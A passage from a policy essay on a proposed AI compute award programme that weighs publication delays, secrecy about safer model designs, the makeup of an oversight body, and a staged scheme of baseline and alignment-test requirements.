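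Delay creates problems for academics. It conflicts with NAIRR's requirement to make results openly available, and other groups can't check a result without the recipe. A doctoral student could miss a conference deadline and lose credit for the idea to a faster rival. Reviewers might also use safety as an excuse to suppress an embarrassing finding. Limiting delays to six months and requiring written reasons for each one would reduce these problems.

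Secrecy also makes it harder to get companies to adopt a safer design, because they won't adopt one they can't examine. Showing it to them privately, however, gives the largest developers a head start. Protecting unpublished recipes from theft could also mean excluding visitors or foreign students. Juijn and colleagues recommend openness "where responsible" and security "where necessary", but someone would still have to decide when each applies.

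Gil and Jha would give oversight of national AI resources to a body made up mainly of representatives elected by AI researchers. This would protect academic freedom, but most of the body's members would benefit professionally from faster progress in AI. A programme whose purpose is safety should probably give some seats to people who wouldn't benefit in this way.

Strict rules also work only if researchers want the award enough to accept them. A group that needs 10,000 GPU-hours can get them from AIRR's Gateway without running any alignment tests, but very few places will provide 1.4 million. The programme could therefore require only a baseline in the first stage, add alignment tests in the second, and delay publication only for the two finalists and any earlier design that turns out to be unusually efficient.
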